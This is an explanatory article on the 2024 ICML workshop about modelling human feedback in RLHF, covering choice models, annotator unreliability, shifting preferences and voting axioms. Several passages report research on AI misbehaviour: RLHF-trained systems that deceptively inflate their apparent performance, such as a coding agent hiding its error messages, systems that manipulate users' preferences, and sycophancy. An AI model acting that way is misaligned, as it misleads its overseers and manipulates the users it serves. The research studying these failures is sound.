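# The ICML 2024 Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment

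## What was the workshop, and which assumptions did it question?

The Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment workshop was a one-day meeting held in Vienna on 26 July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It covered training AI systems on human judgments, a common way of pursuing alignment, meaning AI that acts on the intentions and values of the people it serves. For example, a company that wants a more helpful chatbot will typically show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the chatbot towards the kind of answer they choose. This requires a theory of how people's choices relate to what they want. The organizers thought the usual theory described people badly and that researchers kept reusing it without asking whether it fit.

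### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of it. Normally a designer writes the rule that produces the reward. This is difficult, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), because success at a task like helping in a household is hard to define, and a system may find ways to score well without doing what the designer meant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the handwritten rule with one learned from people. The survey traces the modern form to two groups who independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011, before the name RLHF was in use.

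For a language model the procedure usually has three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, so that it responds sensibly to requests.
2. They collect comparisons. Annotators, the people who supply the judgments, see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model to these choices: a learned function that gives any answer a number meant to express how much people prefer it.
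3. They train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers that score well on the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

In the third step, people don't look at most of the answers. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this separation a practical advantage because developers can test the reward model on its own and train on many examples that nobody has labeled. It also means that the language model is trained to follow the reward model's mistakes.

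Fitting the reward model requires a feedback model, a mathematical assumption that links what a person wants to the feedback that person gives. The usual one for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If answer A has reward rA and answer B has reward rB, the chance that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

With rewards of 2 and 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices that annotators actually made. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the fitted gap is about 1.

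A more general version covers any number of options. Researchers call a person "Boltzmann-rational" if the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × r), where r is the option's reward and β is a rationality parameter that sets how noisy the choices are. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always picking the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. For the same rewards of 2 and 1, a β of 0.5 lowers the chance of choosing A to 62%, while a β of 5 raises it above 99%. Researchers cannot separate β from the size of the rewards using choices alone, because someone with rewards of 4 and 2 and a β of 0.5 has the same choice probabilities as someone with rewards of 2 and 1 and a β of 1. They often fix β at a single value for everybody.

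"Rational" is slightly misleading, since a Boltzmann-rational person makes plenty of mistakes. These mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows. Someone who reliably picks the longer of two answers, but on reflection doesn't care about length, does not fit this model. If a developer still uses it to learn from that person's choices, the resulting reward model will favor longer answers.

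### What the organizers objected to

On ICML's workshop site (2024), the organizers called the assumptions behind current methods "highly questionable" and gave three examples: that a human acts rationally, that feedback is unbiased, and that all humans give similar feedback and have similar opinions. They made the same criticism of learning from demonstrations, where a system infers what people want by watching them perform a task. In the abstract on the conference's own page, *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, Kleine Buening, Sikchi and colleagues question whether people form their beliefs rationally, as well as whether they decide rationally.

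Each assumption corresponds to a part of the formula. Rationality means that choices follow the logistic curve. Absence of bias means that the r inside the curve reflects only what the person wants, and not also, for example, a bias towards confident prose. The formula assumes that people are similar because it uses a single r for everyone who contributed data. If 73 of 100 annotators chose A, all 100 might lean mildly towards A and waver, or 73 might firmly want A and 27 firmly want B. The fitted gap is the same in both cases, although a developer might reasonably want to handle them very differently.

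In *CfP*, a call for papers posted to a machine learning mailing list, Sikchi (2024) asked prospective contributors how to model human feedback, how to learn from diverse feedback, and how to ensure alignment "despite misspecified human models". Unlike the first two, the third question assumes that the model of the person will be wrong and is about what a developer can still guarantee.

### The meeting in Vienna

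The workshop ran from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. in rooms Schubert 4–6 of the Messe Wien exhibition center. ICML's schedule lists at least ten other workshops during the same hours, including one on AI safety and one for reinforcement learning researchers.

Seven people organized it, four gave invited talks and another four sat on a panel. The affiliations below are those of the time.

| Person | Role | Affiliation | Field |
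|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Kleine Buening | Organizer | The Alan Turing Institute | Reinforcement learning |
| Christos Dimitrakakis | Organizer | University of Neuchâtel | Reinforcement learning, decision theory |
| Scott Niekum | Organizer | UMass Amherst | Robot learning, reward learning |
| Constantin Rothkopf | Organizer | TU Darmstadt | Computational cognitive science |
| Aadirupa Saha | Organizer | Apple | Learning from preferences |
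| Harshit Sikchi | Organizer | UT Austin | Reinforcement and imitation learning |
| Lirong Xia | Organizer | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | Computational social choice |
| Ariel Procaccia | Speaker | Harvard University | Computational social choice |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Speaker | MIT | AI alignment, inferring goals from behavior |
| Tracy Liu | Speaker | Tsinghua University | Behavioral and experimental economics |
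| David Lindner | Speaker | Google DeepMind | AI safety, learning from feedback |
| Daniele Calandriello | Panelist | Google DeepMind | Reinforcement learning theory |
| Adam Gleave | Panelist | FAR AI | AI safety, robustness |
| Rin Metcalf Susa | Panelist | Apple | Learning rewards from preferences |
| David Krueger | Panelist | University of Cambridge | Deep learning, AI safety |

Kleine Buening and colleagues wanted perspectives from outside machine learning, and named behavioral psychology, economics and computational social choice, which uses computer science to study rules for combining many people's preferences into one decision. ICML's call for papers (2024) lists a broader range of topics, including bounded rationality (economists' term for decisions under limited time and attention), the effort people put into deciding, and assortment selection (choosing which products a shop should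 offer together). Researchers studying assortment selection have long needed to know how one option affects the appeal of another.

It is hard to establish what the invited speakers argued, because the public pages give only their names. The entries for Hadfield-Menell's *Invited Talk* (2024) and Liu's *Invited Talk* (2024), for example, have neither a title nor an abstract. The speakers' published work is a better guide to their views, though not to what they said at the workshop. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), which Procaccia co-wrote, applies social choice theory to RLHF. *Mapping Out The Space Of Human Feedback For Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and Baur, 2024), which Lindner co-wrote, presents a taxonomy of the kinds of feedback people can give.

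Most contributors presented their papers as posters in two sessions, one over lunch (ICML, *Poster Session 1 & Lunch Break*, 2024) and one over afternoon coffee (ICML, *Poster Session 2 & Coffee & Snacks*, 2024). The call also promised contributed talks for "a small number" of the accepted papers. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* was chosen for one, according to the code page that the GitHub user xqlin98 maintains for it. The paper concerns a user who wants a good prompt for a language model but can't see its inner workings. The user says which of two prompts produced the better response, and an algorithm then decides which two prompts to try next. The abstract describes such comparisons as "significantly easier and more reliable" to obtain than numerical scores. The program thus included work that relies on comparisons as well as critical posters such as *RLHF and IIA*, in which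 Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that the standard choice models can reward responses at odds with what people prefer.

### How much an accepted paper counts for

Submissions closed on 31 May, and reviews were due two weeks later. Papers had to be four to eight pages long, excluding references and appendices. Review was double-blind, and authors could not respond to reviews. The organizers told reviewers that they were "generally leaning towards acceptance" unless a paper had glaring technical flaws or raised ethical concerns. They also asked reviewers to review their assigned papers even if the topic was outside their expertise, and said the program chairs would look more closely at those cases.

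Acceptance therefore means that a paper suited the theme and that nobody spotted an obvious error in a quick reading, not that anyone checked the proofs or reran the experiments. Such light review is normal for a workshop, and it lets authors show unfinished work to the people best placed to criticize it. The workshop was also non-archival. It published no proceedings, and authors could submit papers that were already under review at a journal or larger conference, or send them to one later. Some of the papers may have passed stricter review elsewhere, and the weight of the others depends on their arguments or data. The accepted papers discussed below are a selection from the program.

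### Had researchers neglected these assumptions?

The organizers wrote that the assumptions "remain mostly unchallenged by the community" and that the alignment literature had mostly neglected their role. This amounts to claiming that researchers relied widely on the assumptions but had done little to examine them.

The first claim is well supported. Three months before the workshop, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, observed that most existing RLHF work assumes preferences are fairly homogeneous and encodes them in a single reward model. Ye, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback With General Preference Model*, likewise wrote that most prior work makes the Bradley-Terry assumption. But both papers set out to drop the assumption they describe, which is some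 evidence against the second claim.

Earlier meetings had also taken up related questions. In July 2023 Saha, later one of the Vienna organizers, co-organized an ICML workshop in Honolulu. Its program, *The Many Facets of Preference-Based Learning* (Saha, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues), includes a contribution by William Knox, Niekum and others, who had questioned the standard feedback model by proposing that people judge behavior by regret. Sikchi also contributed. The topics included social choice theory, econometrics and assortment selection, and *CALL FOR PAPER* (Viktor, 2023) said that the core ideas had been "percolating through our communities for a long time". At the end of that year, *Do You Prefer Learning with Preferences?*, a tutorial at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, covered a range of preference models and their links to econometrics and social choice. Researchers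 also met in Berkeley in December 2023 to discuss social choice and AI safety, and their meeting contributed to a position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, 2024). Six weeks before the Vienna workshop, Malmö hosted a workshop called "RLHF (what is it good for?)", for which HHAI's *RLHF WiiGF 2024* (2024) invited positions from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science.

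Surveys had also discussed the issue. In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues have a section on feedback models and another on the difficulties of human labeling. They refer readers to a 2023 survey by Stephen Casper and others for the debate over whether systems might manipulate their human teachers or exploit errors in human judgment.

The organizers have a reasonable case, though. The 2023 ICML workshop in Honolulu, *The Many Facets of Preference-based Learning*, took a noticeably different approach. It presented preference feedback as "usually easier to collect and less biased" than numerical ratings, and aimed to find more uses for it. One paper there, *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, treats the human judge as a "ranking oracle" that an algorithm can query for an ordering of candidates. It proves that the algorithm converges and uses it to improve generated images.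 The mathematics is useful, but it doesn't take the judge's psychology into account.

Nathan Lambert, an RLHF researcher who attended the Berkeley meeting, gave more direct evidence in Interconnects' *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment*, where he admitted that he had had "no idea" whole subfields of economics, including social choice, were devoted to problems he was working on. If someone that close to the subject had missed them, many others probably had too. Later in 2024, in a NeurIPS workshop talk titled *Putting the H Back in RLHF*, Kirk also described early alignment work as resting on restrictive assumptions about human behavior.

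The charge that these assumptions were neglected seems fair for how people were training language models, but overstated for the literature. Specialists had been challenging the assumptions for some time, in communities whose work the engineers mostly did not read. The organizers listed bringing those communities together as their first goal, which is easier to defend than the claim that nobody had raised the matter.

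In *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) counted the Vienna workshop among a growing number of alignment workshops at AI conferences, and complained that the perspective of human-computer interaction research had been "notably absent" from them. The workshop's 2024 list of topics does not name human-computer interaction.

### Vancouver, 2025

A second edition took place at ICML in Vancouver on 18 July 2025. Kleine Buening was the only original organizer to return. Five new organizers joined him, including Belen Martin Urcelay and Andreas Krause, who had contributed a paper with Ramponi to the 2024 workshop. That paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Text Feedback*, proposed learning a reward model from what people write instead of from which answer they pick.

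The program by Martin Urcelay, Carroll and colleagues, *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*, lists four talks, this time with titles. Matthew Luebbers of Georgia Tech spoke on robots that explain and justify their advice to human teammates. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University drew lessons for AI from how humans align with one another. Natasha Jaques of the University of Washington discussed fine-tuning language models for individuals and for plural values. Valentina Pyatkin of the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington addressed the weaknesses of comparison data. In her abstract, *The Limits of Preferences*, she attributes much of the divergence between annotators to their differing viewpoints, a finding that matches the third of the 2024 objections. *Panel* lists Casper, Zhou and colleagues (2025) as members of the panel that followed.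 ICML's site for the second edition (2025) has a slightly different line-up that includes Hadfield.

The program lists eight contributed talks, one of them without a time slot, and about 60 posters. Several talks addressed the 2024 themes directly. One introduced a choice model in which the context of a decision affects the choice. Another presented a dataset meant to capture diverse preferences, and a third found that dropping a handful of preferences can change which language models rank highest. Other talks were more applied, such as one on using expert feedback to generate medically accurate images of skin disease. The posters covered a wider range of topics, including rewriting advertisements and defending against jailbreaking, so a paper's inclusion in the program is little evidence that it examined a model of human feedback.

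The main change of scope in 2025 was the inclusion of feedback that does not come from people. ICML's *Call for Papers* (2025) added reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the judgments, to a list of topics otherwise close to that of 2024. Kleine Buening (2025), in *[CfP] ICML 2025 Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, added the question of how to learn from synthetic feedback and asked about misspecified "feedback models" where the earlier call had said "human models". The addition makes sense, but it does not remove the original problem. An AI judge learned its standards from human data or from instructions that people wrote, so a developer who uses one has to worry about the judge's own quirks as well as those of the people behind it. The site's overview still described the assumptions as mostly unchallenged, in the same words as the year before.

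There seems to have been no third edition in 2026. Neu and Paquette chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals, up from about 150 proposals a year earlier. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) names 43 of the 44, and none is a third edition. Whether the organizers applied is not public. That July, ICML's *Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) workshop in Seoul took up part of the same subject, the problem of conflicting values across diverse populations.

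## What if people judge badly or change their minds?

Reward models often put more weight on length or agreement with the user, and less on factual correctness, than people would want. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a poster at the Vienna workshop, attributes this to annotators' knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases, which keep their choices from reliably matching their own preferences. For example, someone comparing two long answers to a medical question can quickly see which is longer and which agrees with the person who asked, but finding out which is correct might take an hour and some medical training.

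Developers could respond by asking annotators only easy questions, by giving them an AI assistant, or by replacing most of their judgments with an AI's. According to the poster, these options are probably impractical at scale. The correction it proposes is an adjusted Bradley-Terry model that developers can add to existing training methods. The model accounts for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match what the annotator values.

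In its simplest form, such an adjustment multiplies the reward gap by a reliability term α:

P(annotator k chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αk × (rA − rB)))

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) calls this a trust-scaled Bradley-Terry model. α works like the rationality parameter β, except that each annotator has their own α. To deal with length and accuracy, α also has to vary with the quality the annotator is judging.

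Suppose, using invented numbers, that accuracy and length are each worth 1 to annotators, but that they judge accuracy with a rationality of 0.2 and length with a rationality of 1. They will pick the longer answer 73% of the time when two answers differ only in length, but the accurate one only 55% of the time when two differ only in accuracy. A developer who assumes a rationality of 1 for both will infer that length is worth 1 and accuracy only 0.2. The reward model will then score a long, wrong answer well above a short, correct one, although the annotators value the two equally. A developer who knows that the rationality for accuracy is 0.2 can divide the inferred 0.2 by it and recover the true value of 1.

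The correction requires more data because choices that are close to random carry little information. In this example, the developer needs about 20 times as many comparisons to estimate the accuracy gap as precisely as the length gap. The result also depends heavily on the rationality estimate. If the developer estimates the rationality at 0.1, the accuracy gap comes out as 2.

The poster tests its adjustment where annotators are likely to give unreliable feedback. The resulting preference models assign a higher value to factuality and other important characteristics than models produced by existing methods. This is the right direction, but the higher value may not be correct, and someone still has to supply the reliability estimates.

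### Estimating reliability without the right answers

Statisticians have worked on this problem since at least 1979, when Dawid and Skene published what *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes as the classical method for estimating annotators' reliability from repeated noisy labels. The right answers are unknown, so the method first estimates them from the annotators' votes, then scores each annotator against those estimates. The next round gives more weight to the votes of annotators who scored well, and the process repeats until the estimates settle. *RE-PO* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. It treats the correctness of each preference label as unknown and gives labels that seem wrong less weight in training.

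Such methods rate annotators as more reliable when they agree with each other, but agreement is a good guide to accuracy only if annotators make different mistakes. If most of them favor confident prose, the few who check the facts will look unreliable. In the trust-scaled formula, a negative α describes someone who tends to pick the worse answer. Reversing the sign of every α and every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons alone can't show whether the annotators are mostly right or mostly wrong. To settle this, a developer needs something besides the comparisons, such as a few questions with known answers or an assumption that most annotators do better than chance.

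In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used a committee of reward models as an outside check on human feedback. Over 25% of the feedback they examined showed low or no agreement with the committee. It is hard to say how much of this disagreement is human error, since reward models are usually trained on preference data themselves.

AI assistance may not solve the problem either. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalyzes earlier work in which simple protocols seemed to help people check the output of more capable models. It finds that the evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

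Some errors are worse than noise because they lead evaluators to prefer the worse behavior. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study evaluators who see only part of what a system did and choose according to what they believe happened. They prove that, under certain conditions, RLHF is guaranteed to produce a system that deceptively inflates its performance, overjustifies its behavior to make an impression, or does both. For example, a coding agent that hides its error messages may look more successful than one that displays them. A positive α cannot describe evaluators who are misled in this way, because it implies that they pick the better behavior more than half the time.

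### Training on unreliable feedback

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, tested how much damage bad supervision does. In most of their experiments, a small language model stood in for the fallible human, writing example answers for a larger model to imitate and then judging which of the larger model's answers were better. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. For the instruction-following task, the researchers also hired people to work under time limits.

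Imitation worked fairly well. The larger models became more accurate than the small ones they imitated, though far less accurate than models trained on correct examples. The comparison stage, which used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, added little or nothing and sometimes made the model worse. On the mathematics problems, DPO worked again when the researchers replaced the unreliable judge with one that always picked the better answer.

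Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. A weak penalty lets the model learn the judge's mistakes, but one strong enough to prevent this keeps the model too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors it picked up by imitation. They instead use the same comparisons to fix the example answers. If the judge prefers a model-written answer to the original example, they replace the example with that answer, then retrain the model on the revised set. This method beat DPO on all three kinds of task, and also when the time-pressed people were the judges.

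Unreliable comparisons still contain useful information, but standard preference training can fail to extract it. The researchers also warn that methods designed for random labeling errors may not help much here, because errors from faulty reasoning or social bias tend to be systematic.

### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

So far the annotators have been trying to report which option has the higher reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggest that people often judge something else. The workshop organizer Scott Niekum is one of the authors. They consider tasks in which people compare short clips of behavior, such as a robot moving through a room. The standard model assumes that people add up the reward collected during each clip, which the paper calls the partial return:

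P(clip 1 over clip 2) = logistic(return of clip 1 − return of clip 2)

The alternative is that people compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have predictable results, this shortfall, or regret, is

regret(clip) = V(start) − [return of clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation. The choice probability is then

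P(clip 1 over clip 2) = logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a return of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The first clip has no regret, while the second has a regret of 4 because the robot has spent two steps and will need two more to undo them. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip about 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what they would do.

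When luck is involved, the paper's general formula compares each action's average result with that of the best available action. Under this formula, buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even in a clip where the ticket wins, whereas the standard model favors the winning clip.

The difference also affects what a developer can learn. If every step in the robot example were worth 2 more points, each step would earn 1 point instead of losing 1. The standard model's predictions for clips of equal length would stay the same, because the additions cancel, but the best strategy would now be to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited data would always identify the right strategies if people follow the regret model, but not always if they follow the standard model.

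To find out which model better describes real people, the researchers taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. After excluding people who hadn't understood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. They scored each model by its average prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better). Guessing 50–50 scored 0.69, the standard model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. This means the standard model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%.

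That is a real but modest improvement, and most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained. The practical benefit was clearest with small training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, where the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With larger sets, both models led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually did slightly better.

The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that people can recognize good decisions. The researchers deliberately chose a game in which the best move was hard to find, so the model did well even though this assumption did not fully hold. But the game is still an easier case than most, because the experimenters had just explained its rewards to the participants.

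It is less clear how much this matters for chatbots. The two models make the same predictions if both clips start in the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same request meet these conditions. The choice of model matters more for robots, and perhaps for excerpts from long conversations.

A follow-up, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), tries to reduce the mismatch by getting people to answer the way the developer's model assumes. This could make their answers easier to interpret, but the approach would be less attractive if it taught people to leave out something they cared about.

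### Does a better model of people copy their faults?

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue against fitting AI to observed human behavior before deployment. Observed choices contain biases, such as a tendency to agree or to favor whichever option comes first, and collecting more data does not remove them. They think people are fairly good at stating rational principles but rather bad at following them. They would prefer developers to start from explicit principles, for example by training a model on a written constitution or on rule-based rewards.

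This is a good argument against treating behavior as the target, but a weaker one against using behavior as evidence, as most of the proposals above do. In the accuracy and length example, the developer models the annotators' weakness to remove it from the reward. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* applies similar reasoning to mistaken beliefs. If an evaluator approved of an agent's work because she wrongly thought the program ran, her approval is evidence that she values working programs, not broken ones.

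This reply is incomplete, because the same choices can reflect a value or a bias. Someone who keeps choosing long answers may value length or may be biased towards it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, cite earlier results showing that it is impossible in general to learn people's biases from their behavior. A developer therefore has to make assumptions about which choices are mistakes. Rodemann and colleagues are right that data alone is not enough, but whoever writes their principles has to make a similar judgment.

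### When the system can change what people want

Carroll and colleagues focus instead on what an AI system should aim for if a person's preferences change, possibly because of the system itself. Their paper appeared both as a workshop poster and at the main ICML conference.

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of situations (called states), a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a single reward function. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, replaces the single reward function with a family of them, one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the system, such as beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change the person's cognitive state as well as the rest of the world, so the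 person may approve of an action now but disapprove of the same action later.

In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them at first, so the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, which he would not have wanted, and every later exposure scores +100. If doing nothing scores zero and the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, showing him conspiracy theories has the higher total from the third step onwards and reaches 800 points after ten steps.

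Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon, meaning how far ahead the system plans, reliably removes the incentive to influence people. With a horizon of one or two steps, the system has no incentive to convert Bob. But a short-sighted recommender will choose clickbait, because the reward is immediate and the loss of users' trust comes later, whereas a more patient one would not.

They then compare eight definitions of what the system should maximize. Each gives a different answer to whose evaluation counts.

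| Definition | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any manipulation is worthwhile if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | The system gives up on helping people develop further, and may still influence them badly |
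| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | In most of the examples, only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person for the worse |
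| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of which may end up worse off than without the system | If the versions disagree enough, only doing nothing qualifies |

Initial reward can hold people to goals they come to regret, even though it looks like the safest option because the system ignores later preferences and so gains nothing by changing them. The paper's example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose great ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

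These are toy examples with numbers chosen to make a point, so they show that each definition can fail but not how often it would in practice. The paper also assumes that the designer knows all of a person's possible reward functions, and that doing nothing is a well-defined option. The first assumption makes the negative result stronger, because the difficulty remains even with that knowledge. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled the theory.

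Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF for language models resembles final reward, since annotators judge an answer after reading it. Training can then favor whatever wins them over, including flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving things out. They cite sycophancy, the documented tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, as consistent with this. But sycophancy is weak evidence that the models are changing anyone's preferences, because annotators who liked agreement from the start would produce the same behavior. The unreliable-feedback poster also explains it without any change in what people want.

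### Reactions that nobody records

People also change over much shorter periods. A reader may be amused by an answer's first paragraph and irritated by its third, and a single judgment at the end doesn't show this. Another workshop paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti et al., 2024), models such reactions. At each step, the reward depends on the text so far, the next word and an internal state that the system never observes, such as the reader's mood or confidence in where the text is heading. The system sees only the feedback, which may arrive at several points in the text.

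A simple way to handle hidden states is to treat every possible history as a separate situation, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four combinations of situation and action at each step, there are more than a trillion histories of 20 steps. Kausik and colleagues give algorithms for which the corresponding part of the learning effort grows only polynomially with the number of steps. They also show that algorithms built for ratings can't be adapted to comparisons in the obvious way, and they provide a conversion that works. The results are theoretical, and the paper does not measure anyone's internal states.

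The framework models feedback more realistically, but its objective is to maximize the total reward the person experiences, given whatever internal states arise. This is close to what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Because the system's output affects the person's mood, a system that learned to predict moods well could also increase that reward by steering them.

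## What if people disagree?

Annotators who know what they want and report it accurately may still want different things. Suppose 60% of them prefer a short answer to a question and 40% prefer a long one. A single Bradley-Terry model fit to all their choices gives the short answer a reward lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The lead is small, but a model trained to maximize reward will give everyone the short answer. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model only softens the effect. If the model starts out writing each answer half the time and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, after training it will write the short one about 98% of the time.

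This might be acceptable if the 40% cared little about length, but the comparisons don't show how much they care. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that when comparisons don't record who made them, no method can reliably recover the average of people's rewards, even with two people, two options and unlimited data. For example, the short answer wins 60% of the time if both people favor it by 0.41, but also if one favors it by 100 and the other disfavors it by 1.39. Its average lead in reward is 0.41 in the first case and about 49 in the second.

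### Reward learning as an election

Two months before Procaccia spoke in Vienna, he, Ge and their co-authors released a paper that treats reward learning as a voting problem. In their model, annotators are voters and answers are candidates. Unlike in an ordinary election, most candidates never appear on a ballot, because the language model will write answers that nobody has compared. The voting rule therefore has to generalize from features, which are numbers that describe each answer. Each voter has a weight for every feature, and an answer's reward to that voter is the weighted sum of its features. The rule must also produce a single set of weights and use it to rank all the answers.

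Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Ge and colleagues consider four:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every voter ranks A above B, the result does too.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some set of weights produces it, that ranking is the result.
- **Majority consistency:** an answer that most voters rank first comes first.
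- **Winner monotonicity:** if a voter moves the winning answer up, it still wins.

They prove that Bradley-Terry fitting and a broad family of similar methods violate the first two. The table shows a small case modeled on their proof, with invented weights. The 60% group gives the two features weights of 1 and 3, and the 40% group gives them −1 and 0. Voters compare every pair of answers and always choose the one they assign the higher reward.

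| Answer | Features | Reward to the 60% | Reward to the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| A′ | 1.9, 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| B′ | 0.9, 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C, but the fitted model ranks C higher. It has only two weights, and the 14 of 15 pairs that the groups disagree about largely determine them. C and C′ have nearly the same features, so getting their order wrong adds very little to the total error.

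The Pareto violation depends on the restriction to weighted sums. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, who was also an invited speaker, showed in 2023 that a reward model fitted without this restriction ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that satisfies Pareto optimality. Real reward models are neural networks, which can learn their own features, so they may violate unanimous preferences less often than the proof suggests.

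Majority violations occur even without the restriction. Suppose the 60% rank the short answer first, the long one second and a rambling one last, while the 40% rank the long one first, the rambling one second and the short one last. The short answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The long one beats the short one only 40% of the time but always beats the rambling one, so it averages 70% and the fit ranks it first. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since the long answer is nobody's last choice and might be a fair compromise. But the short answer would have won if the rambling one had not been in the data, which is harder to defend.

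Ge and colleagues propose a rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that meets all four axioms. An answer scores a point for each rival it beats by majority vote. The rule gives first place to the highest-scoring answer that some set of weights can rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference. It then fills second place the same way, keeping the first fixed, and continues down the list. In the table's example, it returns the 60% group's ranking, with C′ above C.

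The 40% get very little from this, since the winning answer is the one they like least. The axioms protect unanimous and majority preferences, but not minority ones. Using the rule also requires knowing which answer most people prefer in every pair, whereas a real annotator compares only a few pairs. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this from samples, and they describe their results as theoretical. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a more practical algorithm that accepts incomplete preferences. The algorithm violates the first two axioms less often than a Bradley-Terry fit restricted to weighted sums.

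In a position paper at the same ICML, Conitzer and colleagues made the wider case for social choice theory, the study of how to make collective decisions. They argued that developers who collect conflicting feedback are already making such decisions and should use the theory to do so.

### How much can the average person lose?

A developer could instead aim for the highest average satisfaction. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a technical reason to prefer averages or weighted averages. Comparisons reveal each person's rewards only up to a constant, so many sets of rewards fit the same data. A weighted sum is the only way to combine people's rewards that is guaranteed to give the same best policy for all of these sets. A rule that helps whoever is worst off, for example, would depend on the unknown constants.

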